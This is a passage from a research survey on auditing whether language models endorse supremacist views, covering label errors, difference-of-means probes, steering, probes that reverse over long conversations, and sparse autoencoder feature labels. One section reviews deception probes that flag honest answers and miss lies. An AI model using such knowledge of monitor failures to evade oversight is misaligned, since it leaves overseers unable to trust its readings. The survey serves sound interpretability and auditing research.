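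*The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) tests whether it helps to give models information about the account behind each post. Its example is the *Jüdische Allgemeine*, a Jewish weekly that often reports antisemitic incidents and is very unlikely to be expressing antisemitism when it does. The information helped most of the older models in the study.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of events and asked whether the events were antisemitic. GPT-4o recognised 94 percent of 4,410 incidents on university campuses and 98 percent of 4,522 incidents from an ADL database. It wrongly flagged none of the invented reports of harmless events such as Passover seders, but GPT-4o had also written those reports, so it might do less well on real news. The much smaller Llama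 3.2 3B wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the harmless reports, which rose to 13.4 percent when the researchers added definitions of antisemitism to the prompt.

All these studies used English or German. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* reports that every chatbot ADL tested was worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. An auditor shouldn't assume a model that labels text well in English will do as well in other languages.

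### How bad labels get into an audit

A probe learns whatever separates texts labelled hateful from those labelled harmless. Gligorić and colleagues cite earlier work showing that existing datasets include mentions of hateful language that annotators labelled as harmful. This may be partly because annotators are typically asked whether a text contains hateful language, and the correct answer for a history textbook may be yes.

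An accurate label can still mislead someone who reuses the dataset. Halevy and colleagues studied neutral reports that are labeled "antisemitic" because of the events they describe. If an auditor used these reports as examples of antisemitic text to train a probe, the probe would learn to detect journalism about antisemitism.

A little algebra shows what happens to a direction built by subtracting averages. Let *E* be the average activations on texts that endorse the ideology, *R* the average on reports and refutations, and *N* the average on unrelated texts. Suppose a share *r* of the "hateful" set is really reports and refutations, and a share *s* of the "harmless" set is too, with the rest of that set unrelated. The direction is then

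(1 − *r*)*E* + *rR* − *sR* − (1 − *s*)*N* = (1 − *r*)(*E* − *R*) + (1 − *s*)(*R* − *N*)

The auditor wants *E* − *R*, the difference between endorsing the ideology and reporting on it, without *R* − *N*, the difference between texts about the ideology and texts about something else. In the Dolma sample, five of the 30 documents were news or a rebuttal, which would make *r* one sixth. If the harmless set contained no reports, the direction would include five sixths of *E* − *R* and all of *R* − *N*. Correcting the labels would restore the missing sixth of *E* − *R*, but the auditor would also have to fill the harmless set with reports and refutations to remove *R* − *N*.

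Testing the probe on more texts from the same dataset won't expose the problem. Suppose again that a sixth of the "hateful" texts are reports and that the harmless set has none. A probe that perfectly separated endorsement from reporting would appear to miss a sixth of the hateful texts, while one that flagged everything about the ideology would appear to miss none, so the auditor would pick the worse probe.

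The names given to a sparse autoencoder's features can mislead in the same way. A careless labeller might call a feature "white supremacist rhetoric" even if it activates strongly on both propaganda and news coverage of that propaganda.

### A rubric that asks what the author is doing

Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, warn that when researchers train a classifier on texts that crowdworkers labeled by their own understanding of hate, the classifier takes the place of a written definition.

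*XGUARD* (2025), a benchmark for extremist content, has more explicit categories. Propaganda covers ideological persuasion, justifying violence and glorifying extremist acts. Recruitment covers calls to action and appeals to group identity meant to expand the movement. Like praise, both are things an author does with the ideology. But the scheme applies only to texts that have already been flagged, and it has no categories for reporting or rebuttal. An auditor would need to add them, because a history passage flagged by mistake could at best be labeled "unknown".

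The choice of question changes the labels on the five texts about white rule:

| Text | Does it contain the claim? | Does the author praise the ideology, spread its propaganda or recruit for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The historian's report | Yes | No |
| The critic's refutation | Yes | No |
| The propagandist's speech | Yes | The character does, the novelist doesn't |
| The own-voice answer | Yes | Yes |
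| The hiring decision | No | No |

Only the second question distinguishes the historian from the assistant that asserts the claim. The novel needs another label to show whose words they are. Neither question detects the hiring decision, so better text labels can't replace comparing decisions.

A good rubric is hard to write. Agarwal and colleagues had an expert assess three structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric, two written by AI systems and one adapted from published research. All three scored 1 out of 5 for clarity. In the short version of one definition, a text qualifies if it refers to a protected group and "conveys" hate towards it, for instance through a negative stereotype. A text that repeats a stereotype to refute it might or might not qualify, depending on how an annotator interprets "conveys".

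### Recognising hate without taking a side

Claude came first in ADL's comparison of how well six models identify and counter antisemitic and anti-Zionist theories, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL rates Anthropic’s Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism* (2026). Identifying a theory shows only knowledge of it, since a committed white supremacist would probably be very good at recognising white supremacist propaganda. Countering a theory at least involves saying something against it.

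Classification errors don't reveal a model's attitude either. Gligorić and colleagues attribute GPT-4's high error rate on replies about Jews to the model's sensitivity to the names of certain groups, though the errors might look like hostility. Whatever the cause, moderation based on these classifications would remove posts by people who answer antisemites online.

A model's judgments about harmful content also depend on the persona it is playing. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave six models a political test under 200,000 invented personas. They then picked out personas with extreme political positions and had the models classify harmful content while playing them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but personas with different politics differed in how readily they called content harmful, and on a politically targeted task they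 tended to defend their own side. The study tested ordinary political leanings, so applying the result to supremacism is an extrapolation. Still, it suggests that a model with good overall accuracy could consistently excuse abuse from one side more than the other.

A bias of that kind would be relevant to endorsement, because deciding which posts to remove is like ranking job applicants. The developer could test for it the same way as with the paired job applications, using posts that attack different groups in otherwise identical words. However, a difference in which posts are removed might only reflect a reaction to a group's name.

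## Evidence from probes

Even with correct labels, an auditor can build a probe that classifies knowledge of an ideology as endorsement. What the probe learns depends on which texts the auditor contrasts, and a small example with invented numbers shows why.

### Building a probe from two averages

The simplest kind of probe uses a direction found by subtracting averages, so researchers call it a *difference of means*. With positive texts that have the property and negative texts that lack it, the direction is

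*w* = mean activations on positive texts − mean activations on negative texts

A new text with activations *h* gets the score *w·h*. The auditor flags the text if its score is above a threshold, such as the midpoint between the scores of the two averages.

Suppose a model's activations are just two numbers. The first is high when a text contains supremacist content, and the second is high when the text endorses that content. A supremacist tract has activations (3, 1) and a recipe has (0, 0). If the auditor contrasts tracts with recipes, *w* is (3, 1) − (0, 0) = (3, 1). The tract scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, the recipe scores 0, and the midpoint threshold is 5.

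The historian's report has as much supremacist content as the tract but doesn't endorse it, so its activations are (3, 0). It scores 9, and the auditor flags it. A forum post that endorses the ideology in coded language has little recognisable supremacist content, so its activations are (0.5, 1). It scores 2.5 and passes.

If the auditor replaces the recipes with reports that have the same content as the tracts, the content cancels out and *w* becomes (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1), with a midpoint threshold of 0.5. This probe sorts all four texts correctly.

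| Text | Activations | Tracts against recipes: *w* = (3, 1), threshold 5 | Tracts against reports: *w* = (0, 1), threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supremacist tract | (3, 1) | 10, flagged | 1, flagged |
| Recipe | (0, 0) | 0, passes | 0, passes |
| Historian's report | (3, 0) | 9, wrongly flagged | 0, passes |
| Coded endorsement | (0.5, 1) | 2.5, wrongly passes | 1, flagged |

Fitting the first probe with a more sophisticated method would not have helped. Content and endorsement always occur together in the tracts and recipes, so no method could determine from them which of the two the auditor wants to detect.

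Researchers often grade probes by their AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The first probe has an AUC of 1 on tracts and recipes alone, but 0.75 on all four texts, because it scores the historian's text above the coded endorsement and so gets one of the four positive-negative pairs wrong.

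### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the model has a separate axis for endorsement and that this axis means the same thing in every text. Either assumption could be false. A model might represent approval of a claim about Jews along one direction and approval of a claim about immigrants along another, so a probe trained on the first would miss the second. Reports also tend to be calmer than tracts, so a contrast between real reports and real tracts would reflect tone as well as stance.

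The example has no axis for who holds the view either. The propagandist's speech in the novel contains an endorsement, so its activations might be (3, 1), the same as the tract's. To train a probe that tells them apart, the auditor needs labels that record whose endorsement it is. *A conceptual framework for ideology in online discourse* (2026) has such a coding scheme. Coders record whether a text states the author's own thinking or somebody else's, and separately whether it supports or rejects the position. The author counts as holding the view only if the text is coded "author" and "support", so an approving report of someone else's position, coded "other" and "support", doesn't qualify.

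Even with these labels, detecting each part separately wouldn't be enough. The critic's refutation contains both an author stating their own thinking and support for supremacism, but the support comes from the people the critic is answering. A probe that only adds up evidence for "author speaking" and "support" could flag the critic. To avoid this, the probe would need a direction that depends on who supports what, and there may not be one.

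### Harmful requests and requests that only sound harmful

The historian's problem occurs in real probes too. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four models to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones. The training prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. One safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, and its harmful counterpart is about how to kill a person. The alarming words therefore occur on both sides, as they do in the contrast between tracts and reports.

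On types of XSTest prompt absent from the training set, the probes had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93. The best classifier using only the prompt text reached 0.73, so the probes had learned something beyond the wording. The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a benchmark by different authors, where the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64.

An AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an auditor has to choose one. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, 29 to 42 percent of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't, and at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. Testing the probes only on ordinary instructions would have made false alarms look rare.

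Thresholds also transferred badly. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90 percent of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. An auditor who sets a threshold on supremacist tracts and then applies it to an assistant's answers could have the same problem.

These probes classified requests rather than ideologies, and the OR-Bench labels came from the benchmark's own moderation process, which can be wrong. Still, the probes flagged about a third of the harmless but alarming prompts, even though their training data was designed to separate harm from alarming words.

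### Probes for political perspective

The closest work to a probe for supremacism is about mainstream politics. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) found that models represent liberal and conservative perspectives along a line, with similar perspectives closer together. The researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another.

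Three later studies trained probes on different kinds of political text. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used tweets by members of the US Congress. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) used an existing collection of liberal and conservative texts.

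| Study | Models probed | What the labels record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tam | Llama 3.1 8B | The party of the politician who wrote each of 190,491 tweets | AUC of 0.945 for a trained probe, 0.715 for a difference of means |
| Hu and colleagues | Eight open models | The side GPT-4o had instructions to take | Average accuracy of 92 to 96 percent for trained probes, 64 to 92 percent for a difference of means |
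| Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Whether each of 2,560 texts is liberal or conservative | 90 percent accuracy for the best attention head |

The trained probes in the table are logistic regressions, which choose *w* by trial and correction instead of subtracting averages. The gap between 0.945 and 0.715 doesn't establish Tam's conclusion that the model represents partisanship along several dimensions, because the trained probe is also a single direction. A simpler explanation is that tweets from both parties vary a lot in topic and style, and a trained probe, unlike a difference of means, can give less weight to the activations that vary most for such reasons. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a poor difference-of-means score that the information is absent.

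Asking the model can also miss information. When Tam asked Llama directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with an AUC, and many tweets give no hint of party. But the activations probably contained more information about the authors' politics than the model's answers did.

Hu and colleagues object to using a single left-right axis. They trained separate probes for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, which is left-wing, correlated at 0.85 with the direction for state authority, which they class as right-wing. In a late layer the correlation was −0.17. The separate probes also generalized better to statements from other sources than a single left-right probe did. Supremacist movements similarly combine racial hierarchy,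 conspiracy theories and authoritarian politics, so a single "supremacism" probe might mix things that a model represents separately, although none of these studies tested that.

### What happened when researchers steered along these directions

All three teams also added their directions to the activations to see whether the output changed. Tam tried this on 150 prompts. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model described a fairer and more effective system when pushed left and a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed right. The rightward version attributed this to a real Republican congressman and included a tax estimate that Tam could not trace to him. The model repeatedly invented quotations from real people. Its answers to some prompts with no explicit politics also changed. Asked where to move, it recommended Austin and Portland when pushed left and Oklahoma City and Omaha when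 pushed right, but its advice on cars and home energy stayed about the same.

The interventions had inconsistent effects. When steered to the right, the model still produced text opposing the repeal of Obamacare. Removing the partisan direction led to a neutral description of Bernie Sanders but a conservative-sounding objection to Medicare for All.

Gurgurov and colleagues measured steering with the Political Compass Test, which asks respondents whether they agree with each of 62 propositions. They computed a difference of means for each of 256 attention heads, a quarter of the model's total, and added each difference to its head's output. In English, the answers moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the instructions. Differences computed from English texts also shifted the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but often made more of them unusable. At the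 strength they used in their main English test, pushing the model towards liberal answers in Turkish raised the average number of unusable answers from under 1 to about 33.

In individual examples from Hu and colleagues, Mistral 7B's answers became more critical of inherited wealth when the researchers steered the model toward the political left and more supportive when they steered it toward the right.

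### Whose view a political probe reads

None of this yet shows that the probes detect the model's own political views. Tam's labels record the party of each tweet's author, so a probe that predicts them detects something about the author. A model can recognise a Republican's tweet without holding Republican views, just as a historian can recognise a Nazi's speech without being a Nazi.

Tam interprets the direction as the model's picture of its user, which the model then reflects back. But the experiments didn't involve users whose politics the model could infer. The model was mostly finishing sentences that could have come from a press release or a newspaper column. The invented quotations suggest that the direction may instead help determine which side's speaker the model portrays. For example, steering the model left on a sentence about expanding the Supreme Court produced a made-up quotation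 from Barack Obama calling expansion a grave threat. Obama is a Democrat, but that opinion is more common among Republicans. At least in that case, steering seems to have changed the speaker more than the view expressed.

The labels used by Hu and colleagues record which side a written statement takes. A model could represent that equally well if it disagreed with the statement, so the labels don't establish their claim that their vectors detect a model's internal stance. They also describe a gap between the model's "internal intention" and its output, based on the *logit lens*, a method that turns the activations at each layer into predictions of the next word. When they pushed Mistral rightward on a question about taxing the rich, "negative" was the top prediction in many layers, until the last two replaced it with the beginning of "subjective". This shows later layers overriding an intermediate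 result, but it is poor evidence of a hidden opinion, because the researchers had just pushed the model towards "negative". Without any push, the model leaned towards calling the tax positive, which is more informative.

Gurgurov and colleagues come closest to testing what the assistant says in its own voice, because they use the Political Compass to ask for its opinions. They showed that steering along the directions can change the opinions it states, but not that an auditor could have learned those opinions by reading the unsteered activations. To test that, they would need to record readings without steering and check whether the readings predict the assistant's answers.

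Kim and colleagues describe their finding more cautiously, as a representation of perspectives that a model can reflect. That description also fits the other probes. An auditor who trained a similar probe on supremacist and anti-racist speeches would probably get a good detector of supremacist speakers. If the probe then gave a high score while the retrained assistant was summarising a speech, the score would show only that the assistant recognised the speaker as a supremacist.

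### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A probe could measure the right property when the auditor tests it and a different one later. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a probe that measures whether an answer is factual.

They wrote yes-or-no questions on basic science and on what kind of system the model is, and gave each one to Gemma 3 27B with both possible answers. They recorded the activations on the word "Yes" or "No" and trained a logistic regression to tell true answers from false ones. To summarise how well a direction worked, they computed

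margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, true answer) − *φ*(*q*, false answer)]

where *φ* is the probe's score and the sum runs over all the questions *q*. The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall and negative when false ones do.

A simple prompt reversed the researchers' first factuality probe. They told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few questions with wrong answers. The probe then scored wrong answers to new questions as more factual than right ones. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed. The researchers suspected that these probes had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the right one. So they trained a new factuality probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, to find a direction that gave the same result in both.

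This sturdier probe still reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had written the model's side. One, from an earlier study, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declared itself a god. By the end of each, the probe scored false answers about the conversation's subject as more factual than true ones. Gemma's own accuracy also fell, from 78 percent to zero on the chakra questions and from 86 to 36 percent on the consciousness questions.

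Results on general science questions hardly changed. The probe still gave higher scores to the true answers, and Gemma still answered 95 percent of the questions correctly. An auditor could therefore easily miss the failure by testing the probe mid-conversation on unrelated questions, finding that it worked, and trusting its reading on the one subject that had changed.

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth as Gemma took each part. A settled belief would be unlikely to change with every message. After the chakra conversation, adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the readings part of the way back. Stories had a much weaker effect. When the researchers replayed an exchange in which the assistant's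 reply was a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, drafted beforehand with another model, Gemma's readings on that subject barely moved.

So an auditor who wants to test a probe against fictional supremacists needs to include long conversations in which the assistant itself plays the propagandist, because these may break a probe that still works when the model writes a propagandist into a story. Suppose that such a conversation swapped the second number in the two-axis example, so that an endorsing answer had activations (3, 0) and a report had (3, 1). The good probe, with *w* = (0, 1), would then flag the report and not the endorsement, even though it had passed every test on single prompts.

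A reversed reading wouldn't show that the assistant had become a supremacist by default, but the role may still affect what it tells the user for the rest of the conversation.

The study covers only a few conversations and concepts, and supremacism isn't one of the concepts. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model changed in a similar but weaker way, while the 4-billion-parameter one hardly changed. The researchers also measured the activations after the answer was already in the text, so those activations can't have caused it. In a separate experiment, they steered activations just before the answer. On the chakra questions, the same steering made Gemma answer yes more often at the start of the conversation and less often at the end. On the consciousness questions, it had the same effect at both points, so testing a direction in one long conversation doesn't guarantee that steering along it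 will have the same effect in another.

### Deception probes that flag honest answers

Researchers have worked on deception probes for longer than on ideology probes, and the two tasks are similar in one respect. A lie and an honest answer can be about the same subject, so a deception probe has to detect whether the speaker is being honest about it.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing method in which the researcher gives a model the same statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researcher cuts the statement off a few tokens before the end, ideally before it becomes clear whether it is true, and trains the probe to tell which instruction preceded it. This is like contrasting tracts with reports in the invented example, except that the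 wording of the statement is identical.

On Gemma 2 9B, the resulting probe had an average AUC of 0.689 over ten test sets. On one of them, which pressures models to contradict facts they have learned, the AUC was 0.374, worse than guessing. The probe scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in about 63 percent of pairs.

In one example, the prompt told the model to speak for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

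Matching the content therefore did not isolate deception. The two instructions differ in whether the speaker is honest, but also in what character the model should play and how that character should behave. An auditor who contrasts "answer as a white supremacist" with "answer as an anti-racist" would run the same risk. The probe could detect whether the assistant is following a role, and might then miss an assistant that gave supremacist answers without being told to.

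Natarajan and colleagues propose replacing the general probe with several targeted ones. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. On the test set where the original probe scored 0.374, the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. Picking the best targeted probe for each test set raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797. But they picked those probes after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper bound, and a developer should expect less. The best single probe they could choose in advance averaged 0.721.

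They also made artificial test sets, each with a known kind of deception. The probe targeted at that kind beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases, but it ranked among the top three probes in only 8. Some of the targeted probes seem to detect much the same thing. They advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them, train probes for it and test them on realistic examples of it.

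This also supports using more specific probes for ideology. An auditor worried about hiring would do better to train and test probes on hiring decisions than to look for supremacism in general. In Natarajan and colleagues' experiments, the choice of instructions explained about 71 percent of the variation in how well probes worked, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5 percent. They take this as evidence that the probes capture an intention to deceive. But we would also expect this result if the probes capture the assigned role, so to tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need examples in which the assistant deceives or discriminates without being instructed to.

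### The missing probe for supremacist stance

A search of research preprints found no probe trained specifically on extremist or supremacist stance, and none trained to separate endorsing a claim from quoting it. The search was not exhaustive, and companies may have unpublished probes of either kind. In one of the nearest studies, Patel and colleagues prompted models to classify hateful content and used their written answers, not their activations. The political studies did use activations, but for ordinary party politics. That work is also at an early stage, and Nourji (2026), in *Congressional and European Parliament Ideology Representations*, describes it as an open question whether the findings about the US Congress extend to other political systems.

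An auditor who wanted such a probe would have to build it. The auditor could find texts for the historian, the critic and the propagandist fairly easily, but examples of an assistant endorsing supremacism in its own voice are harder to find because developers train assistants not to do it. The developer in the running example has the assistant's old answers, but if those are the only examples of endorsement, the probe may learn to recognise the old model's style rather than endorsement.

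The hiring decision is even harder because every endorsing text in such a training set would state or hint at a supremacist claim, while a ranking of job applicants contains no claim. In terms of the two-axis example, the auditor would have trained the probe where the content is 3 and would be using it where the content is 0. To find out whether the endorsement axis appears there, the auditor would have to test the probe on rankings already known to be biased.

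## Evidence from feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from unlabelled text, so an auditor might use one when there are no labelled examples of an assistant endorsing supremacism. If the SAE's dictionary already contained a feature for endorsing white supremacy, the auditor wouldn't have to build a probe. But the features come without names, and the usual way of naming them doesn't distinguish endorsing an ideology from knowing about it.

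### How a feature gets its name

A person or another model names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the ten most activating passages for each feature, none longer than 32 tokens. They let the model answer "Cannot Tell" and separately asked it to check its own summaries. But 32 tokens is about two dozen words, often too few to show whether a hateful sentence comes from a pamphlet or from a historian quoting one.

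Researchers can score a feature's label by giving it to a model and asking the model to predict where the feature will be active. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare labels written by three models. The correlation between predicted and actual activity, which would be 1 for a perfect label, averaged 0.19 for labels by QwQ-32B, 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. A feature's label depends partly on which model wrote it, and even the best of these labels described their features only loosely.

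Labels are more reliable when a feature is strongly active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features fitted their descriptions. Strong activations fitted well, but weak ones fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They chose four features with simple meanings, so the label on a "racism" feature might be less reliable. They also found it hard to measure whether a feature is active on every text that fits its label, so an auditor can't treat an inactive "racism" feature as proof that a text contains no racism.

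### A public example from Llama

Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up features of open models, has a page for feature 24900 in layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini labelled it "terms and phrases related to racism and white supremacy". The feature is one of 32,768 in its dictionary. It is active on 0.012 percent of tokens, or about 380 tokens in the site's sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each.

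This is the base model, which its developer hadn't yet trained to be an assistant, so it has no default assistant whose views the feature could reveal.

Even in an assistant, the label would leave most of the auditor's questions open:

- **Stance:** a recruiting leaflet, a court judgment against its author and an essay refuting it could all contain such terms.
- **Holder:** the terms could be the writer's own, a quoted extremist's or a fictional character's.
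- **Words or subject:** the feature might respond to particular terms, or to any discussion of white supremacy, however worded.
- **Use:** the model might rely on the feature to continue a racist text, to recognise one, or for nothing at all.

Neuronpedia also lists the output tokens that the feature's direction would raise most if it acted on the output directly. They include "builtin", "wake" and "Vectorizer", which have no obvious connection to racism. This is expected because most of the model's layers come after layer 4 and process the activations further. The list therefore doesn't help show how the model uses the feature.

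If its label is accurate, the feature should be active on the historian's report, the critic's refutation, the propagandist's speech and the model's answer in its own voice, but not on the hiring decision. It would then make the same errors as the probe trained on tracts and recipes.

### Hate-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In the best-known discovery of hate-related features, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found many features related to racism, sexism, hatred and slurs in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They kept the examples out of the main paper because the passages that activated these features most strongly were so offensive.

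The researchers trained their SAEs on text similar to the model's original training data, without any conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. The labels therefore describe what the features respond to in other people's writing, not in the assistant's own answers.

Templeton and colleagues thought such features were unsurprising, since a model trained on varied text needs them to predict that text. They wrote that the existence of the features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a more interesting question is when the features become active. Clamping a hatred feature made the model write racist text, but they noted that this didn't mean it would do so in normal operation.

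One of their features is active on text about gender disparities at work, such as a remark that nurses are mostly women. Labeling it "gender bias" could mislead an auditor, because it would also be active on text by sociologists and equality campaigners who discuss these disparities without endorsing them.

In a second example, the researchers gave the model a request for instructions on making methamphetamine, with an answer that began "I", and estimated how much each feature contributed to the next word being "cannot". A general harm feature, which is active on texts describing drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, contributed most. This feature apparently helped the model recognise the request as harmful, which it had to do to refuse. An auditor who saw only that a harm feature was strongly active might have concluded that the model was about to do something harmful.

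That result came from one prompt, and the contributions are approximate. The researchers checked the method on another prompt, which asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They removed features one at a time and recorded the effect on the answer. Eight of the ten features with the highest estimated contributions were also among the ten whose removal had the largest effect, compared with three of the ten most active features. They called the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that the most active features may not be the ones that most affect the answer.

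Similarly, a white-supremacy feature could be strongly active when an assistant declines to write a supremacist leaflet or a moderation tool flags one.

The dictionary can also give false reassurance because it omits some concepts the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it occurred in training text. They estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features, and their largest had about 12 million. A coded term from a small extremist forum could easily be too rare. The model might still represent it through a combination of broader features, so an auditor who finds no matching label can't conclude that the model doesn't represent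 the term.

The hiring decision is even harder to assess. Templeton and colleagues observed that weak activations of the hate-related features sometimes correspond to subtler discrimination, but labels are least reliable when a feature is weakly active. If a racism feature is weakly active while the assistant ranks applicants, the cause could be discrimination, the mention of a Black students' association on a CV, or noise.

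### Features that respond to telltale words

A feature can separate two sets of texts very well by detecting a few words that are common in one of them. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that supposedly detect reasoning do this. They required a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to ignore phrases that merely sound like reasoning, and to stay active when the reasoning is reworded but its logic stays the same.

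Their mathematical argument explains why an SAE might favour telltale words. Suppose that reasoning texts share one cue, such as the word "wait", but otherwise vary along many directions. In the simplest case, the SAE's penalty on activity subtracts a fixed amount from each feature and sets it to zero if nothing is left:

*fᵢ* = max(*hᵢ* − *λ*/2, 0)

Here *hᵢ* is the strength of the activations along feature *i*'s direction, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. In an invented case with *λ* = 0.6, a cue with a strength of 1 along a single direction keeps a strength of 0.7. If the rest of the reasoning has the same total energy (the sum of the squared strengths) spread evenly over 100 directions, its strength along each is only 0.1, so all 100 features go to zero and the dictionary loses that part of the reasoning. Real SAEs are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues offer the argument only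 as a motivation for their experiments.

The experiments compared reasoning texts with ordinary web text in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and selected the 100 features that differed most in each. Inserting a few of the words or short phrases that most activated each feature into the ordinary text raised the activity of 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination.

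That range includes small effects. The share of features with large effects, where average activity rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, was between 23 and 66 percent in the 14 main combinations. The researchers also inserted the words in several ways and classified each feature by its strongest response, which raises the shares.

For 248 of the features that had passed this test, Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexample: texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and reworded reasoning that should not. Typical triggers were openers such as "Let's break down" and the formal phrasing of exam questions. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

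This standard is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature to search for exceptions, and a feature that was right most of the time could still fail if the search found enough of them. The result also doesn't rule out that models represent reasoning across many features at once. But the study gives an auditor good reason to doubt any feature chosen only because it is more active on extremist texts than on ordinary ones. Extremist writing has its own vocabulary, so such a feature may only be responding to particular words.

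### Features of a model that has learned nothing

A high score for a feature's label doesn't show that the model has learned the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, then tested whether Llama could use a label to judge which tokens activated the feature.

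In many settings, labels for the randomised models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores fell to roughly chance only when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that a repeated word was represented by different numbers each time.

A randomised network can't write a sentence, let alone hold a view. But it turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can still find features for particular words, and a labeller can describe them accurately. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the randomised models they still responded to only one or a few.

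The Llama feature, labelled "terms and phrases", is in layer 4. Ma and colleagues note that early layers mostly process individual words, so the feature may well be a word detector, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### The same tests for an "extremism" feature

An auditor could adapt these tests to a feature labelled "extremism". The table shows how three kinds of feature should respond to four test texts.

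| Test text | Feature for the movement's words | Feature for the subject | Feature for endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe with a few of the movement's terms inserted | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| The historian's report, reworded to avoid those terms | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| An own-voice endorsement in ordinary words | Inactive | Active | Active |
| The hiring decision | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

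A feature that the recipe activates could still be useful to a moderator, but it isn't evidence of endorsement.

Several of these tests depend on rewording a text without changing its stance. Ma and colleagues used a model to reword the texts, but models often confuse reports with endorsements, so a person should check the test texts. The auditor also needs to test the feature on the propagandist's speech, because a feature that passes all four tests might still respond to endorsement by a fictional character.

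To run the random baseline, the auditor would randomise the audited model's weights, train an SAE on the randomised model, and search for "extremism" features in the same way. If the search finds similar features with similar scores, the auditor's evidence doesn't even show that the audited model has learned about extremism. If it doesn't find them, the evidence would show only that the audited model knows about extremism, since a trained model that rejects the ideology would also pass this test.

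### What a safety catalogue adds

Templeton and colleagues found their features mostly by trying prompts. Safe-SAIL is a more systematic catalogue, with 1,758 labelled features from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror. Hate isn't a separate domain, so an auditor looking for supremacism would have to search under politics and terror.

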